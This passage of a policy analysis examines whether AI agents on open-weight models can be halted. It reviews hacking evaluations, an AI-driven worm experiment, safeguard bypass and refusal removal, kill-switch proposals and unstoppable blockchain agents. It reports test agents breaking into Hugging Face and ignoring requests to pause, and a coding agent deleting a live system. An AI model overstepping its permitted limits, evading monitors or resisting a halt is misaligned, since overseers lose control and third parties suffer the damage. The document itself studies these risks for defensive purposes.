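Kimi K2.6, with a trillion weights, is in between. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s for the four-bit version. As with Kimi K3, enthusiasts can probably run it on less hardware if they accept low speeds.

Agents that need the best open-weight models at a useful speed still mostly depend on clusters, as do large groups of agents that use those models all day. At the forum's prices, a well-funded gang could buy enough desktop computers to run a few agents, and a company, university or government could buy a full server. Everyone else would realistically have to rent.

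A rented cluster gives outsiders less control than a hosted model does. The cloud company can switch off the machines, but it doesn't normally read what the customer's model writes, so it may not learn about a fraud until a victim complains. There are also many such companies. Runpod's *deploying kimi k3 in 4 bit on a single 8xb300 pod* explains how to start Kimi K3 on one rented server, and Umans, a small operator, offered the model from the day its weights came out without any agreement with Moonshot. If one company turns a customer away, the customer can copy the files to another. Dean Ball's proposal for identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing would help most here, because it would apply to all the companies.

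None of this affects an agent that runs on Qwen3.6 27B or a similar model. Its owner needs only a gaming computer, and the worm in the Toronto experiment also ran on a single GPU.

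## Controlled tests of which harms need frontier capability

A gaming computer can run a model that no outsider can switch off, but this is a problem only if the model is good enough to do harm. Some harms require a fixed level of skill whoever the victim is, while others require more skill than the defenders have.

### Fixed thresholds and races

A harm has a *fixed threshold* if the capability it takes stays about the same over time. Writing a convincing fake invoice is an example. At first only hosted models could do it, and the host could have closed a fraudster's account. Once an open-weight model is good enough, local agents can do it too, and they keep the ability because nobody can recall the weights. If closed models pass the threshold at time *t* and open-weight models trail by a lag *L*, the harm becomes local at

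t + L

or somewhat later for people who can't yet afford the hardware.

Other harms are *races*. To break into a company through a flaw in its software, an attacker needs a flaw that the company hasn't repaired. Suppose closed models can first find a particular flaw in April and open-weight models can find it in October. A company that uses a closed model to find the flaw and repairs it by July has nothing to fear from local agents in October. A company that takes until January is exposed for three months. Local attackers get an opening when

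p > L

where *p* is the time defenders take to find the flaw, repair it and install the repair, counted from the day closed models could first find it.

Some harms require only a fixed level of capability, and a better open-weight model permanently adds to the number of these that local agents can do. Others depend on a race between attackers and defenders, which a better open-weight model makes more dangerous only if defenders fail to keep ahead. Most real crimes mix the two. Invoice fraud requires a fixed level of capability, but companies can make it harder by phoning their suppliers. Hacking is usually a race, though many hackers use old flaws that somebody forgot to repair, which doesn't require keeping up with defenders' latest work.

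### How far open models trail at hacking

The most detailed tests concern hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in July 2026, compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally take someone with more than ten years of it. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

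A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier, and kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until it got stuck at step 11. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because the institute has fewer simulated networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. The second explanation would fit the results on long software projects, where smaller open-weight models also fell behind.

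The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts would help if V4 Pro fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly estimated that the model matched Opus 4.6, released in February, in hacking ability. In general ability it only matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December, so open-weight models were then closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

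The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which came out in July. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven. If attempts are independent, ten attempts with Kimi K3 would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), though on a real network each failure might alert someone.

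Kimi K3 did worse at writing *exploits*, programs that use a software flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants. The institutes used ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 produced no exploits of the most serious kind, which let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, whereas the leading models produced them for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

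The security company Irregular found a similar contrast in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from mistakes much better than GLM-5.2, but it had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges. So in the summer of 2026, difficult exploits still seemed to require a closed model. In August, Epoch AI wrote that no open-weight model had this level of ability, so OpenAI and Anthropic controlled access to it through their programmes for approved users.

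### GLM-5.3

That changed within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights about two weeks later. Anthropic then compared it with Mythos Preview, the model it had kept from the public since April because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives Anthropic's figures: on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of six could easily be chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks the scores were 4% and 6%, while both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. (The institutes' figure of 20 out of 41 came from a different set-up and can't be compared directly.)

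One of Anthropic's researchers also let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. This matters more than the ExploitBench result because that benchmark tells the model where the flaw is.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making open-weight models look dangerous. But other testers also measured a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing exploits as GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result the company has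 recorded for an open-weight model.

GLM-5.3's lag behind the closed frontier depends on the test. Mythos Preview was announced a little under five months before GLM-5.3's weights were released. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of how well models write exploits for realistic systems.

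Lyptus Research measured the lag in a third way, by how long a hacking task takes a person. Across 291 tasks, open models trailed by about 5.7 months, The Decoder reports. The length of task that the best models can complete has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. By the formula used for METR's time horizons, the best open model can therefore handle hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. Giving an open model more tokens might make up some of the difference. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. If open models benefit as much, a person with their own hardware and plenty of time could get a model to complete considerably longer tasks than it can in a standard test.

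GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion weights, which would take up about 160 GB at four bits each. That is too much for a 128 GB laptop but only about a tenth of what Kimi K3 needs. A small criminal group could afford a machine with enough memory for it.

### What hosted models will agree to do

All these comparisons are between models at their best. To measure capability, CAISI and UK AISI ran most of their tests of American models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, but a criminal with an ordinary account can't turn those filters off.

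The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it.

In CAISI's tests, whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended on its wording. The model refused most openly malicious requests, such as those for help with sabotage, but never refused when CAISI simply gave it ten exploit-writing tasks to carry out as an agent. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, whereas the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Someone with the weights can also remove the refusals altogether, which Vonk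 says costs about $1,200 for GLM-5.3.

A local model that trails hosted models by six months may already be the most useful one available to a criminal, because a hosted model's extra ability is of little use if the model refuses the request. Safeguards on hosted models still stop people who can't or won't run a local model, but they also give serious attackers a reason to switch to one.

Hosted safeguards can also be bypassed. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that reliably defeated the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model that runs locally, a host can then repair its filters and close the accounts that used those prompts.

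The filters may also have slowed open-weight developers. The Decoder points out that a lab distilling Claude would collect few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks those requests. If this held Kimi K3 back, it didn't do so for long. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says Chinese labs have been tuning their open-weight models specifically for security work.

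### The Toronto worm

GLM-5.3 needs an expensive computer. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) tested how much damage a much smaller open-weight model, one that fits on a single GPU, could do. The researchers built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and had the model direct it. They ran the worm 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines.

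On average, the worm found weaknesses on 31.3 machines per run, took control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4 (62% of the network). It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, by reading published warnings about them.

Unlike Conficker, whose copies could only repeat prewritten attacks, the Toronto worm could try a different attack when one failed. More than half its attempts failed, but other copies tried the same machines again in different ways. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of succeeding, three attempts would break into 82% of the machines. The worm took control of about 74% of the machines where it had found a weakness, so some were probably too hard for it however often it tried.

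The worm runs its model on the machines it infects, so no provider could suspend it. Switching off the attacker's own computer wouldn't stop it either, and no other single machine controls the rest. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at AI companies would make no difference. The argument against protocol design is right for attacks like this one, because an agent protocol wouldn't help against a worm that doesn't need to find partners, prove who it is or get paid.

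Unlike most local agents, the worm runs on machines whose owners don't want it there. This helps defenders, because anyone who finds a copy can switch it off with the owner's consent. Copies on machines without a GPU also depend on infected machines that have one, so isolating the GPU machines would disable several copies at once.

The worm also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, far longer than worms that repeat a fixed attack. It gained roughly three machines a day on average, so staff who found and isolated more than three a day could have reduced the number of infected machines. The worm might spread faster in a larger network, and it will spread faster as models get faster.

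Guan and colleagues propose that companies use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses and automate the testing of repairs. Companies could also divide their networks into small segments, so that one infected machine can reach only a few others, and verify every request for access. They could monitor for the behaviour of an autonomous agent instead of known malicious code. An outside analysis, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), also concludes that dividing networks, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating machines and repairing flaws would all interrupt the spread. These ordinary security measures work whether or not anybody knows that the attacker is an AI.

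The experiment didn't test any of them. Every machine had at least one weakness, every machine could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software, active firewall or monitoring. Guan and colleagues call the open layout a worst case, but they didn't try to hide the worm, as a criminal probably would. The results show that a small model can get through a series of realistic weaknesses without help, but not how far it would get in a company that was watching for it. UK AISI's simulated network has the same limitation, since it contains no defenders and doesn't penalise noisy attacks.

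The experiment also casts doubt on other threshold estimates. In earlier tests, single-GPU models had seemed too weak for this kind of attack, but Guan and colleagues think this was because the testers used simple harnesses. They cite another experiment in which eight hours on one H100 processor improved a model with 32 billion weights by more than 40%. That would cost about $16 at Hyperstack's prices. A local model can therefore become capable of a harm months after its release, when somebody writes better software around the same weights.

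### Harms with less evidence

UK AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking ability. For most other harms, the capability threshold is partly guesswork.

The level of model capability needed for biological misuse is probably fixed, because making a known pathogen doesn't become harder when defenders have better models. The important quantity is *uplift*, or how much more someone can do with a model than with a search engine and textbooks. A good test would give some novices a model and others only the internet, then compare how well each group did at laboratory tasks.

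CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI's benchmark doesn't check whether the answers are right. SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. If GPT-5.5 gives novices dangerous uplift, local models already do or soon will. If no current model does, GLM-5.2's lower refusal rate matters less for now.

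Fraud and harassment require little model capability. Harassers, like the invoice gang, can succeed even if most of their messages fail, so small local models should be good enough to write them. The models' unreliability matters more when an agent has to manage the whole operation, including the accounts that receive the money.

It is harder to tell whether persuasion needs frontier capability. A local model can produce political messages in any quantity, but it isn't clear how many more people a frontier model would persuade with the same number. The answer may also depend on whether the audience hears opposing messages. A fixed level of capability may be enough to persuade someone who hears only one side, while success against well-equipped opponents depends more on having capability that keeps up with theirs.

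In the most recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026, that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld the methods. For now, discovering such weaknesses seems to take models that only a few companies can use. But a mathematical method is much easier to copy than to discover, so if somebody published one, a weaker model or a competent programmer with no model might be able to apply it.

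The defence is to replace the affected algorithms before open-weight models can make the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their switch to newer standards in the first half of 2027. If open-weight models trailed the unreleased models by six to seven months, they could make those discoveries in June or July. The real lag is probably longer, since the usual estimates start from a closed model's release. However, many other organisations will take longer to switch than Anthropic and OpenAI.

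| Harm | Type of threshold | Can local models do it in December 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and harassment | Mostly fixed | Yes, if the operator accepts many failures | Inferred from what the work requires |
| Persuasion | Fixed for some audiences, a race for others | Probably, but how well is unclear | Inferred |
| Attacks on poorly defended networks | Fixed | Yes, even on a single GPU | Several controlled tests, all without defenders |
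| Attacks using new flaws in major software | Race | Sometimes, on a well-equipped machine | Controlled tests of GLM-5.3 |
| Biological misuse | Probably fixed | Unknown | Tests of refusals and knowledge, not uplift |
| Breaking widely used cryptography | Race until systems switch | No sign of it | A public statement without technical details |

### How defenders can use the lag

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a new ability, their developers can give it to defenders first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations searched important software for flaws. Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000. The effect may be visible in public records. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities published by major organisations in June, more than three times the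 highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

When developers publish a security patch, attackers can study what changed to find the flaw and write an exploit that works on anyone who hasn't installed the patch. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which turned eight of them into working exploits.

An open-weight model can now do this too. In October, researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes whose code was public but hadn't yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Open-weight models' lag behind frontier models no longer protects users in the days or weeks between when a fix is published and when they receive it. Developers can shorten that period by releasing the update when they publish the code. Companies that install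 updates late remain exposed for longer, and every flaw that defenders find and publish gives those companies another one to patch.

Developers of open-weight models are best able to lengthen the preparation time, but only before release. Until then, they can monitor users, ban some of them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. UK AISI notes that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options.

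For example, Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in a controlled environment, and published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking and have no plans to lift that requirement after two weeks. Two weeks is enough to find some flaws and warn the affected companies, but many of those companies take months to install repairs. A longer delay would have given them more time, at a commercial cost to Z.ai.

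A developer could also test a model before release and keep the weights private if it crosses a danger threshold. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI agrees and argues that companies shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks openness helps defenders more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July intrusion, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others.

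The two kinds of threshold explain much of this disagreement. Delangue's argument is plausible for races, where defenders can use the same model as attackers. Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The argument is much weaker for biological misuse, because a hospital can't use its copy of the model to undo an outbreak. A sensible policy could therefore allow the release of models with some hacking ability after a delay that gives defenders time to act, and be far stricter about biology.

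Government review has so far focused on closed models. According to The Next Web, the voluntary framework the White House introduced in 2026 examined certain closed frontier models for hacking risks but reportedly didn't cover open-weight models, even though a closed model's developer can still restrict it after release.

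## What deployed systems and incidents show

In June 2026 the US government made a developer withdraw a closed model that was already on the market, the clearest example so far of a halt at the model's host. There is much less evidence about hybrid and local agents, because their owners don't have to tell anyone what they run.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came in a letter at 5:21 p.m. that gave no details of the security concern. Within hours,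 Anthropic had cut off every customer.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. The US government lifted its export controls on the model on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time.

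The order relied on export-control law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls it a "global kill switch" in practice and says that the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the law allows this. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the weights or the source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology to them. Also, one of the rules the department cited concerns military-intelligence users from particular countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from all countries. A lawsuit filed on June 23 raised similar objections, but the government withdrew the order a week later.

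The episode shows that a host can take a model away from all its users within hours, even when the legal grounds are doubtful. It is weaker evidence that a host can stop agents, because Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and an agent's owner could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 and carry on. Blockchain Commons described the immediate disruption as minor because the two models were only days old.

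The behaviour that prompted the order also remained widely available in other models. Anthropic gave them the tasks from the Amazon report and found that several, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's line of open-weight models, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the order lifted. But if the result is right, anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 could have continued the same work during the shutdown.

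The only reason Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans was that it couldn't verify nationality in real time, so better identity checks would have allowed a narrower halt. But such checks would make it easier for a government to exclude people for bad reasons. Blockchain Commons expects identity checks for frontier models to come next and sees this as another reason to own one's model and hardware.

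### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A host can stop misbehaving agents only if it notices them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached outside networks and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, and the agents didn't try to obtain replacement computers. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that these agents were rogue but not sovereign. As a last resort, somebody could have unplugged the machines.

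OpenAI could have stopped the test runs from the beginning but was slow to do so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. In early July, OpenAI's security team repaired an affected system after an outage, and the tests resumed. By July 11, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, eight days later and 22 days after the alarm.

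*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that the agents were unchecked on the internet for four days. OpenAI's more detailed account, published three weeks later, suggests a longer period, since the agents had regained internet access by July 8.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated the model except for restricted research. Nobody could do this to a model with thousands of copies on private computers. But the incident is poor evidence that hosts notice trouble in time. It also may not be typical of customers' agents, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for its tests.

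OpenAI meant most of the agents to work separately, but they improvised a message board where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. The repairs in early July happened to erase the board, and the agents had built another by July 8. Capable agents can apparently replace a missing messaging protocol within days, which supports the critics' view that blocking one achieves little.

Agents on the message board often adopted each other's goals without checking whether they should. When one agent asked the others to wait while it prepared its next step, they did, but on another occasion agents ignored requests to pause. A defender with access to the board might have been able to post a false instruction to stop, much as police posed as peers in the GameOver Zeus botnet. This would have been unreliable, and there is no sign that anybody tried it.

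Hugging Face's own defences ended the intrusion and would have been equally effective against a local agent. This is becoming more important because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

Other incidents also suggest that the systems around an agent matter a great deal. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) examined 22 cases reported between January 2025 and September 2026 in which agents exceeded or tried to exceed their permitted limits. In 13 cases the agents carried on when they should have stopped, and in 20 the surrounding systems let the forbidden action take effect. Stricter systems could therefore have prevented many of these incidents without anyone switching off a model.

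The sample leaves out most of what local agents might be doing. Bouke included an incident only if a developer, an evaluator or an official body had reported it, and criminals don't report what their own agents do. Bollinger and colleagues describe the Loss of Control Observatory, which has collected hundreds of incidents from conversation logs that users share publicly. It can include local models, but only when a user notices a problem and posts the log.

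Some harms happen too quickly for either kind of halt. Bollinger and colleagues mention a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division that was assigned to fix a routine bug in December 2025. The agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. It had legitimate access, so a registry or model host would have had no reason to refuse it. Narrower permissions might have prevented the damage.

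### OpenClaw and other hybrid agents

OpenClaw can use a hosted model, a local model or both, but nobody seems to have published reliable figures on how often its users choose each.

Such figures would be hard to collect. Model providers can count the requests they receive from OpenClaw, but not the agents that never contact them, so their records would overstate the share of agents that use hosted models. Counting agents would also give a different answer from counting steps, because an owner can use a small local model for routine work and a hosted one for the difficult parts. If the hosted model handles only a tenth of the steps but the agent can't finish its work without them, the provider can still stop the work.

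The June order shows how a halt would affect hybrid agents. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the restrictions applied to autonomous agents and internal tools as well as to people who log in themselves. It advises companies to find every program that calls the two models and check what each does when a model becomes unavailable. Many such programs can be set to try another model automatically.

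This weakens the host's power over agents. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, note that a provider can halt an agent instantly by banning its account, but that assumes the agent depends on one provider. Suppose each provider has a 60% chance of catching a fraud in time, the invented value from the invoice example. If the gang's agents can switch between three providers that detect fraud independently, all three have to catch it, and the chance of that is

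0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%

If the agents can also fall back on a local model, providers cannot stop them completely, although the agents may become less capable.

Providers could recover some of this power by sharing information. If a ban at one provider led to bans at the others, the gang would have to deceive all of them, not just one. Providers would need a way to recognise the same customer or agent at different companies, such as the persistent identifiers that Ball proposes. Identity systems could therefore make hosted models easier to halt too. The argument against protocol design leaves out this benefit because it is based on the premise that a host can halt a model without any protocol.

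Hybrid agents are thus evidence for both sides. A single company can still cut many of them off from their model, but their owners can prepare for this, and the June shutdown gave them more reason to.

### What downloads of modified models measure

People who switch to a local model can choose one that rarely refuses. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models, which together had 43.1 million downloads.

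These downloads average about 5,000 per repository, but they don't measure how many agents use the models. A company that tests software on 20 newly rented machines a day could add 7,300 downloads a year by downloading the same model to each one. Hobbyists often try several versions to find one that fits their graphics card, and many people only chat with a model without connecting it to a harness or tools. The count can also be too low, because someone who downloads a model once can copy it to 100 computers or use it to run 1,000 agents.

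Another limitation is that the study's compliance rates, 80% for the modified models and 19.2% for the originals, measure only whether a model goes along with a request, not whether it can carry out the task. A modified model might agree to break into a company's systems and then keep repeating the same failed step. The 19.2% rate also shows that the original models' refusal training was far from reliable before anyone modified them.

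The study is still useful evidence about access. A gang needs only one copy of a compliant model and can choose from thousands of repositories. This supports the premise that nobody upstream can stop a local agent. Refusals are the only way a developer can build stopping into the weights, and other people can remove them.

Bouke's mathematical model helps to show how much this matters. It treats an agent's work as a series of attempts. On each attempt, the agent may succeed in doing something forbidden, with probability *e*. It may instead stop of its own accord, with probability *g*, or a monitor may stop it, with probability *d*. If the agent has no permitted way to finish its task and these probabilities stay constant, the chance that it eventually does something forbidden is

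e ÷ (e + g + d)

The probability *e* equals *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden and *b* is the chance that outside systems let the attempt succeed.

This example uses invented values of 4% for *a*, 50% for *b*, 1% for *g* and 3% for *d*. Then *e* is 2%, and the chance of eventual harm is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. If the agent moves to a local model and escapes the monitor, *d* falls to zero and the chance rises to 67%. If banks, registries and other services then become stricter, so that *b* falls from 50% to 12.5%, *e* falls to 0.5%. The chance of harm returns to 33%, so in this example refusals by outside services fully offset the loss of the monitor.

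They can't do so if the model never stops of its own accord. With both *g* and *d* at zero, the agent will eventually succeed, however small *b* is, as long as it can keep trying. Real agents run out of time, money or targets. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − e)^100

which is 87% when *e* is 2% and 39% when *e* is 0.5%. Stricter services still prevent many of the harms, but the number of attempts becomes much more important. A protocol that makes each attempt expensive, for instance by charging for new identities, would limit a persistent local agent better than one that lets it return for free.

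### Agents on blockchains and in sealed hardware

The owner of a local agent can switch it off, but some developers have built agents that even they may be unable to stop. Many of these agents use a *blockchain*, a public record that thousands of independent computers maintain together. Programs stored on a blockchain are called smart contracts. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) explains that nobody, including a smart contract's author, can change or end the contract unless the author built in a way to do so.

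Agents can also run in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a processor that the computer's administrator can't read or alter. The agent creates its own cryptographic keys there, so its developer never sees them. The processor can produce proof that the agent is running the code its developer published. The agent uses its keys to control a cryptocurrency wallet and perhaps a social media account. It pays for its computing from the wallet. Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, hosts agents of this kind, which issue their own cryptocurrencies and create new agents. Hu and Rong report that the people who deploy these agents can't unilaterally terminate them.

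These agents don't need to have the model's weights because they can buy inference from decentralised computing networks, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026). Suppose two agents buy the same model's output from the same sellers, but the first agent's developer kept a key that can pause it, while the second's sealed all the keys inside the processor. Only the first developer can pause their agent at will, even though the model runs in the same place for both.

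This is direct evidence against the claim that design hardly affects whether agents can be stopped once no single provider is in charge. Most of the design choices involved concern infrastructure, such as the sealed processor, more than the protocols agents use to interact. But the arrangement also includes identity and payment. For example, the ERC-8004 standard gives an agent an identity and reputation on the blockchain that it can take from one service to another.

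However, the example only shows designers removing a halt, which they can do without anyone's agreement. A new halt is effective only if developers accept it or other people insist on it. A developer who wants an unstoppable agent will choose a platform without a pause key. Ball says he has met people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release groups of ownerless agents. This is anecdotal, but such people would avoid a protocol that could stop them.

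"Unstoppable" is also an exaggeration. If a sealed agent depends on one company's hosted model, that company can ban its account. An agent also stops when it can't pay for its next transaction, although anyone who sends it money can revive it, even decades later. Hu and Fangting mention research on Spore.fun in which some agents died out under market pressure. Companies that issue *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, can freeze an agent's funds, and data providers can refuse to serve it. These measures resemble the halts that an agent protocol could provide, and they work on an agent without an off switch.

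As a last resort, the people who run a blockchain can change its rules. The Ethereum community did this in 2016 to deal with The DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts. The change affected the whole network and was fiercely contested, so changing the rules is hardly a practical way to stop individual agents.

Evidence about how these agents behave is still limited. Hu, Liu and Rong write that developers have deployed thousands of them, with a combined market value of $10 billion by December 2024. That value comes from speculation in the agents' cryptocurrencies and is a poor measure of what the agents can do. The best-known example, Truth Terminal, began as a performance-art chatbot and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Botao Amber Hu co-wrote all three of these studies, so they don't confirm each other independently.

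Hu and Fangting explore one possible remedy in a thought experiment about a fictional 2035 rule that requires every blockchain agent to have a human owner and a human heir. They had language models play both the rule's designers and its attackers. Each new check gave the attackers something else to forge or someone else to bribe. In the final round, an agent hired people to pass the identity checks for it and became its own heir. Real registries that tie agents to verified people would face a similar problem, since a criminal can pay somebody to lend their name. The criminal would still have to pay for another name each time a registration was cancelled.

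### What a kill-switch law could reach

American kill-switch proposals mainly target companies. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and apply to certain companies with frontier models, according to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. CyberScoop reports that the government's cybersecurity agency could order these companies to install shutdown controls. The Department of Homeland Security could also order a company to shut down a model, but DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the shutdown would still depend on the company's cooperation.

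Such an order probably wouldn't have helped much in July. OpenAI could already stop its agents, but the people responsible didn't understand what the agents were doing. The bill's requirements to report incidents and preserve forensic records might do more to prevent a repeat, because they would help companies recognise the warning signs.

In June, the government shut down a model without the Act, though on uncertain legal grounds. A law written for the purpose could make a similar order easier to defend in court and set clearer conditions for issuing one.

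Neither approach works well once weights are public. Export rules have an exception for widely disseminated software. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exception even for Fable 5, and the argument would presumably be stronger for a model that anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which an American agency can't easily command. Even a cooperative developer could shut down only its own service.

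| Kind of agent | Effect of a shutdown order to the model's developer | Who else could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Stops it | The services it uses |
| Hybrid, with one hosted model | Stops it until the owner connects another model | The owner and the services it uses |
| Hybrid, with a local model in reserve | Makes it less capable | The owner and the services it uses |
| Open-weight model on a rented cluster | None | The cloud company, the operator and the services it uses |
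| Open-weight model on the owner's computer | None | The owner and the services it uses |
| Sealed agent that buys inference | Little, if others sell the same model | Inference sellers, stablecoin issuers and the services it uses |

Lawmakers could extend such orders to other companies. If model-sharing sites removed a dangerous model, fewer people would obtain it, but those who already had it could keep using it and pass it on, as Grokster's users did with their software. Orders to cloud companies could stop many agents that need a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, if the companies could tell which customers were running one.

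DW describes a separate proposal by six members of Congress to require independent security audits of the most powerful AI models. For an open-weight model, the audit would have to happen before release to affect public access.

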